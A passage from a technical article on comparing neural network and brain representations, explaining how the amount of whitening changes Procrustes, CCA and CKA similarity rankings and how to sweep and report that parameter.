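| Label noise | 0.43 / 0.72 | 0.42 / 0.89 | 0.44 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.55 |
| Augmentation | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.90 | 0.67 / 0.40 |
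| Layer order | 0.98 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.53 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 0.20 |

Procrustes distance tracks outputs better than full whitening does in both networks. It also separates the graph networks by shortcut use, which full whitening fails to do. For the image classifier, however, full whitening is better at detecting augmentation and label noise. PWCCA mostly gives the same results as the fully whitened measure, so its weights make little difference in practice, while SVCCA gives erratic results.

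The published language example is less informative about variance. It uses BERT, with 768 neurons, and a validation set of only 872 sentences from film reviews. With so few sentences, at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations are 1 for any two full-rank models, so full whitening had little chance of distinguishing them.

Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the upper half of the 24 measures across all models and datasets. CCA-based measures did worse overall than alignment-based ones. No measure ranked first in every domain; CKA, for example, came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

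Scaling the matrices to norm 1 also mattered. Klabunde and colleagues tested Procrustes distance with and without this scaling, and on label noise in BERT it scored 0.49 with scaling and 0.86 without. That difference is as large as many of the differences between whitened and unwhitened measures, so comparing two values of α means little unless everything else is the same.

### Which components a high score requires

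In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to a recording from a monkey's brain. As they did so, they tracked how well the artificial data could predict each principal component of the recording.

The largest component appeared first under every measure. The smaller ones appeared at much lower scores under Procrustes distance than under CKA, which could come close to its maximum with many of them still missing. Replacing the recording with random numbers that had the same variance in each component hardly changed the order or timing. Which components a score rewards seems to depend almost entirely on the distribution of variance.

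The researchers derived the reason by replacing a single component with noise of equal variance. The similarity then falls to roughly

- 1 − sₖ² / Σs² for the cosine of the Procrustes angle,
- 1 − sₖ⁴ / Σs⁴ for CKA.

The same steps give 1 − 1/n for full whitening and 1 − f(sₖ)² / Σf(s)² for partial whitening, so α determines how much getting a component wrong lowers the score. Cloos and colleagues did not test CCA or partial whitening, and their results on the order of learning depend partly on the optimization method.

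For each recording, they also noted the score at which a decoder could read most of the task information from the artificial data. They rescaled the Procrustes angle so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the maximum angle. A score above 0.5 was enough for one recording from the frontal cortex, but the threshold for another was 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 0.31 radians. In the second recording, CKA could approach 1 without the artificial data ever matching the recording on whether the monkey was attending to color or motion.

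SVCCA's cutoff may also remove little from noisy data. One of these recordings, for example, has 727 neurons, and it takes 448 components to explain 99% of its variance.

### Equally useful features with unequal variance

The small network described earlier is evidence that variance does not measure how much a network relies on a direction. If it did, there would be no reason to whiten. The network learned an easy and a hard feature equally well but gave the easy one about ten times the variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports the original experiments.

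The easy feature was the value of one of 32 binary inputs, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. To check that the network used both, the researchers pushed its activations along the direction for one feature and watched the outputs. They could flip every answer about that feature without changing any answer about the other. Flipping the hard feature took a smaller push, as expected from its smaller variance.

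With only its two largest principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but identified the hard one no better than chance. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. Training networks on additional easy features moved the hard one into even smaller components.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, since teaching the network the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. Frequency also matters: a feature present in 10% of the training examples had less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. Neither factor affects how well the finished network computes the feature.

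The direction of the bias varies between networks. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, gave the most variance to shape, although they learned shape more slowly than any other feature. Small networks trained with dropout (randomly silencing units) and the Adam optimizer slightly favored the hard feature at moderate dropout rates. The assumption that hard features lie in low-variance directions is therefore too simple a basis for choosing α.

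Variance does matter to a researcher who wants to know what a future model will learn from the network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these activations for a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature. Such a researcher therefore has reason to keep the variances, even though they are weak evidence of what the present network computes.

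### Are small directions just noise?

The usual defense of unwhitened distances is that low-variance directions differ arbitrarily between training runs. Kornblith and colleagues found support for this in pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, which shared mainly their largest components. In a layer with 64 neurons, the shared part had about ten dimensions, matching the number of image classes. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* gives a similar explanation for why CCA fails the depth test. Random starting weights add noise mostly to unimportant components, while neighboring layers of the same network pass those components along and so look alike.

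I think this is right for many directions, but instability across runs is poor evidence that any particular direction is noise. A network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear transformation converts into one another. For instance, it can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which require different intermediate signals. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) report that networks trained only on several hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy features from the same inputs. The directions that differed between runs included the ones the networks used to solve the task.

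Whitening would not fix this, because it can give the intermediate signals more weight but cannot make two different sets of signals correlate. A small α could therefore make networks that solve the same task look even less alike. This was much less of a problem for the fine-tuned copies of BERT because they had a common starting point.

So the case for a small α is stronger when the networks come from one pretrained model, or are snapshots of a single training run, than when they were trained from independent random initializations. This is an extrapolation from a few experiments on fairly small models. The largest model in ReSi has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

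### What the two ends leave undetermined

Tests at α = 0 and α = 1 cannot show what happens in between. Suppose each network has 100 directions. One has variance 100 and carries overall image brightness, which all networks share. Ten have variance 1 and carry task signals. The other 89 have variance 0.0001 and contain noise that differs between networks. The table compares a pair of networks with the same task signals to a pair with unrelated task signals, assuming the covariance matrix is known and there are enough inputs to make chance correlations negligible.

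| Whitening | Same task signals | Unrelated task signals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Procrustes) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Power, α = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ridge, α = 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Full (CCA) | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The gap is about 0.1 at both α = 0 and α = 1, but whitening still makes a difference. Ridge whitening separates the two pairs almost completely because its constant lies between the variance of the signals and that of the noise. The blend at α = 0.5 improves little on either end. If the task signals had the largest variance instead, α = 1 would separate the pairs well, and whitening could only reduce the separation. The results at α = 0 and α = 1 are compatible with either situation.

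The measures in the published comparisons also differ in more than the amount of whitening. CKA and GULP square the singular values, PWCCA reweights them, and SVCCA drops directions, so differences between their scores don't isolate the effect of α. The experiments on regularized hyperalignment and on GULP with different penalties come closest to a direct test, but the hyperalignment experiments scored a classifier across people, and the GULP experiments scored a different distance.

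Klabunde and colleagues suggest studying the parameter choices of individual measures in future work. Their code and trained models are public, as are the 100 copies of BERT, so anyone could run the same tests at intermediate values of α without training any networks.

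## Running a sweep over α and reporting it

The published benchmarks don't cover values of α between 0 and 1, so researchers who want to know whether α matters for their own networks have to compute the distances at several values and compare the results. This sweep separates the conclusions that hold at every tested α from those that depend on how much weight the low-variance directions get, but it doesn't identify the right α.

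### Three networks whose order reverses

Suppose networks A, B and C each have two principal directions, one with a large response pattern (singular value 10) and one with a small pattern (singular value 1). B has the same large pattern as A but a different small one. C has the same small pattern as A, and its large pattern has a correlation of 0.9 with A's. All other correlations with A's patterns are zero. Whether B or C is nearer to A depends on α.

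Let r be the ratio of the large singular value to the small one after partial whitening. The angle depends only on this ratio, so we can set the two sizes to r and 1, which gives every network a norm of √(r² + 1). The large patterns then add r² times their correlation to the sum of singular values, and the small patterns add their correlation. The cosines are

- A–B: r² / (r² + 1)
- A–C: (0.9r² + 1) / (r² + 1)

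The table shows the α that produces each ratio under the three formulas, followed by the angles in radians.

| r | α, blend | α, power | α, ridge | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| 1.78 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| 3.16 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 5.62 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

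B is nearer to A at α = 1, and C is nearer at α = 0. The order flips where r² = 0.9r² + 1, which gives r² = 10. B matches A better than C does by 0.1 in the large direction, but C matches A better by 1 in the small direction, so B is nearer only if the large direction has more than ten times the variance of the small one after whitening.

The α at which the reversal happens also depends on the units. If we scale each matrix to norm √2, as recommended earlier for two dimensions, the reversal moves from 0.24 to 0.69 under the blend and from 0.91 to 0.17 under ridge. Under the power formula it stays at 0.50. The ratio at the reversal is the same in every case, so it describes the reversal better than α does.

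### Choosing the values to test

A sweep starts with the two ends. If they disagree about a comparison that matters, the values in between show where the change happens.

Evenly spaced values of α can be misleading, especially with the ridge formula. In the original units, C is nearer at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and B is nearer only at 1. Because this sweep skips most of the range, a researcher might wrongly conclude that even slight whitening makes C nearer. It is better to choose values of α that space the ratios evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the table. For a layer with many directions, the ratio of the largest to the median singular value can serve as a guide.

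When two neighboring values of α give different orders, repeatedly halving the interval between them locates the flip. There is little point in locating it very precisely, because the A–B and A–C distances differ by at most about 0.06 radians between α = 0.2 and α = 0.3 under the blend, and a sampling error of that size would hide the exact position. Repeating the sweep on random halves of the inputs, each normalized in the same way, gives a range for the flip.

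In netrep, the user can sweep α in the blend formula by creating a LinearMetric object for each value and passing it the same prepared matrices. The other two formulas require whitening the matrices beforehand. The package's k-means clustering function can't be used for the sweep because it fixes α at 1 and imports a module that the package does not contain.

### Comparing rankings instead of raw distances

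The distance between A and B rises from 0.14 at α = 1 to 1.05 at α = 0 only because whitening gives more weight to the direction in which they differ. A larger distance at one α than at another is therefore not evidence that the networks differ more. The order of the distances at each α is easier to interpret.

Euclidean distances need even more care because they also depend on the magnitude of the activations. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes an experiment that applied a change of basis to the features in the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers and measured how far the features moved in Procrustes distance. To give the results a scale, the paper divides each distance by √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖²), the largest possible for matrices with those norms.

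| Network | Procrustes distance | Largest possible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 632 | 2,727 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-152 | 777 | 2,599 | 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,471 | 5,071 | 0.29 |

DenseNet-121 moved farthest in absolute terms, but ResNet-152 moved slightly farther relative to its size. For two matrices of equal norm, these shares correspond to angles of about 0.33 to 0.43 radians. The paper notes that measures in the CCA family are unaffected by this change of basis. Given enough inputs, a sweep from α = 1 to α = 0 would therefore end at an angle of zero, showing that the two sets of features differ only by an invertible linear transformation.

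With more than a few networks, the researcher needs a summary of how the order changes. Two options are the fraction of networks that keep the same nearest neighbor between two values of α and the rank correlation between the two lists of pairwise distances. In the example, A's nearest neighbor changes from B to C, and the rank correlation between the two ends of the sweep is 0.5. The usual significance test for a correlation is invalid here because each network appears in several pairs. Instead, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the network labels in one of the distance matrices and recompute the correlation to get a suitable null distribution.

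Clusters can also change. Standard hierarchical clustering would join A and B first when r² is above 10, and A and C first when it is below 10. Williams and colleagues compared dendrograms for two versions of one distance, and the same comparison would work equally well for two values of α.

Some reversals are inevitable in a large collection. The 48 mouse brain regions give 51,888 comparisons of which of two regions is nearer to a third. The reversals worth tracing are those that would change the study's conclusion, such as whether cortical regions form a cluster.

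*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) handles disagreement between measures by building one similarity matrix per measure, including SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA, and merging them into a single graph. The merged graph emphasizes links that all measures support and usually suppresses weak links that appear under only one. Merging one matrix per α in the same way could identify groups of networks that stay together across the sweep. But it would hide the most interesting fact about A, B and C, that A resembles one network in its large direction and the other in its small one.

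### Finding the directions that cause a reversal

The cosine for two networks splits exactly into contributions from the principal directions of one of them. Let A and B now stand for the partly whitened matrices, and write the singular value decomposition AᵀB = L D Rᵀ as in the Procrustes solution. After the best alignment, AᵀBQ equals L D Lᵀ. If v is a principal direction of the first network, its contribution is

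vᵀ L D Lᵀ v / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The contributions are nonnegative and sum to the cosine. Comparing them for two candidate neighbors shows which contributions are larger for each.

| Pair | α | Large direction | Small direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |
| A–C | 1 | 0.891 | 0.010 | 0.901 |
| A–B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A–C | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

B has a modest advantage in the large direction at both ends of the α sweep. The reversal comes from the small direction, whose contribution to the A–C cosine rises from 0.010 to 0.5.

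In real layers, directions with nearly equal variance are hard to tell apart, and a new sample of inputs can mix them. So it is safer to sum the contributions over bands, such as the first ten directions and the next forty.

Deleting the suspected directions is a good check on whether they cause the reversal. Without the small direction, the distance from A to B is 0 and the distance from A to C is 0.45 at every α, so the reversal disappears. If the deleted direction's response pattern does not recur when the same inputs are presented again, the direction is probably noise, and the order at α = 1 is more trustworthy. If changing the activity along the direction changes the network's output, there is good reason to include it in the comparison.

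### Reversals between the ends

Two networks can rank in the same order by distance from a reference network at both ends of the sweep and in the opposite order in between. Suppose the reference network and networks D and E all have singular values 10, 3.16 and 1. The table gives the correlation of each pattern in D and E with the corresponding pattern in the reference network. All other correlations are zero.

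| Network | Large | Middle | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

D is closer than E to the reference at α = 1 (a distance of 0.43 against 0.63) and at α = 0 (0.88 against 0.93), but under the power formula at α = 0.5, E is closer (0.66 against 0.69 for D). Partial whitening reduces D's advantage in the large direction but still gives the small direction less weight than the middle one, where E matches better.

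The three formulas disagree about this case:

- Under the power formula, E is nearer from α = 0.07 to α = 0.58.
- Under ridge, E is nearer from α = 0.13 to α = 0.98.
- Under the blend, D is nearer at every α.

With two directions, all three formulas produce the same ratios and therefore the same reversals, but at different values of α. With three or more, they can combine the directions in different proportions, so no conversion of α makes them equivalent. The blend raises the large direction too quickly relative to the middle one for E ever to move ahead. Conclusions about intermediate whitening therefore need to be checked with a second formula, but all three formulas give the same results at the two ends.

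### What a stable ranking shows

A ranking that stays the same throughout the sweep does not depend on which tested α the researcher chose. The simplest reason for a stable ranking is that one network matches better in every direction. For example, if the patterns of a network F correlate with A's by 0.5 in both directions, its distance from A is 1.05 at every α. C is always nearer to A than F is, because C matches A better in both directions. A ranking can also be stable when the nearer network matches worse in some directions but makes up for it in others at every tested α, so stability does not prove that it matches better in every direction.

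A ranking that holds at every α can still be wrong. If film frames contain a slow change in brightness that affects some brain regions more than others, those regions may look alike at every α. Every version of the distance also uses a linear alignment, so none can detect that two networks encode the same information in nonlinearly related ways. Nor can a sweep over α test whether the geometry of a network's responses reflects the algorithm it carries out. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the two may be only loosely related.

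A ranking that changes with α is also a result. For A, B and C, one could accurately report that B shares A's dominant pattern and C shares more of A's patterns overall. Reporting only one α would reduce this to a claim that one network is more similar to A.

### Values of α in published work

Published analyses mostly use one of the two ends.

| Work | Year | α | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 2021 | 1, and 0.5 in a test of sample size | Mouse brain regions and image classifiers |
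| Lange and colleagues | 2022 | 0 | Layers of image classifiers |
| Lange and colleagues | 2023 | 1 | Layers of image classifiers |
| Klabunde and colleagues | 2024 | 1 | Graph, language and image models |
| Cloos and colleagues | 2024 | 1 | Artificial data and monkey brain recordings |

The last two used Procrustes measures without whitening (α = 1). The main text of the 2021 paper explains why α usually has to be above 0, but not why its two large analyses use 1 instead of an intermediate value.

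Unusually, Lange and colleagues have used both ends of the α range for the same kind of question. They treat a network's layers as points on a path from its inputs to the correct labels and ask how direct that path is. In 2022 they chose α = 0 for its extra invariances. They switched to α = 1 in 2023, partly because this gives the shape metric nearly the same invariances as the angular form of CKA, their other main measure.

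They object to whitening on geometric grounds because the shortest path between two whitened matrices passes through matrices that are not whitened. For example, halfway between the fully whitened versions of A and B, the shared pattern has size 1, but the average of the two unrelated patterns has size 0.71. The distances at α below 1 still satisfy the triangle inequality, but they are not lengths of paths that stay within the whitened space. This matters for studying paths or averages, but not for rankings.

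Both versions of the work concluded that networks take roundabout paths with many turns close to 90 degrees. This is only mild evidence that the conclusion does not depend on α, because other parts of the analysis changed too. The 2022 version checked that 1,000 images were enough by drawing new sets of 1,000 and looking at how much the results varied. That check can detect random error but not a bias common to all the sets, such as the chance similarity between fully whitened layers.

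Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Differences in Neural Population Activity With Shape Metrics*, apply shape distances to recordings from mice and non-human primates during navigation, image viewing and decision making. In their account, the user chooses which transformations to permit, and different choices give different measures of similarity. On this view, the amount of whitening helps define similarity in a study, so readers need to know it to understand the result.

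In the netrep guide, Williams recommends starting with α = 1. The guide gives no reason, but α = 1 avoids or reduces the problems with formulas, units, near-zero directions and small samples described earlier. However, a researcher who tries only α = 1 won't find out whether the conclusion depends on the largest directions.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to reproduce a distance and judge how much it depends on whitening:

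- **Formula:** blend, ridge or power, and whether the distance is angular or Euclidean. The name of the software is not enough if the code might change.
- **Normalization:** how the matrices were centered and scaled, and whether the scatter matrix was divided by the number of inputs.
- **Inputs and neurons:** the number of each, and the number of dimensions left after reduction or padding. For convolutional layers, this includes whether image positions count as inputs or as neurons.
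- **α and how it was chosen:** the values tested, the criterion, and whether the choice came before or after seeing the distances.
- **Results at both ends:** the main ranking or clustering at α = 0 and α = 1, with the ratio at which any important reversal occurs. If there are too few inputs for a meaningful result at α = 0, the smallest usable α can take its place.
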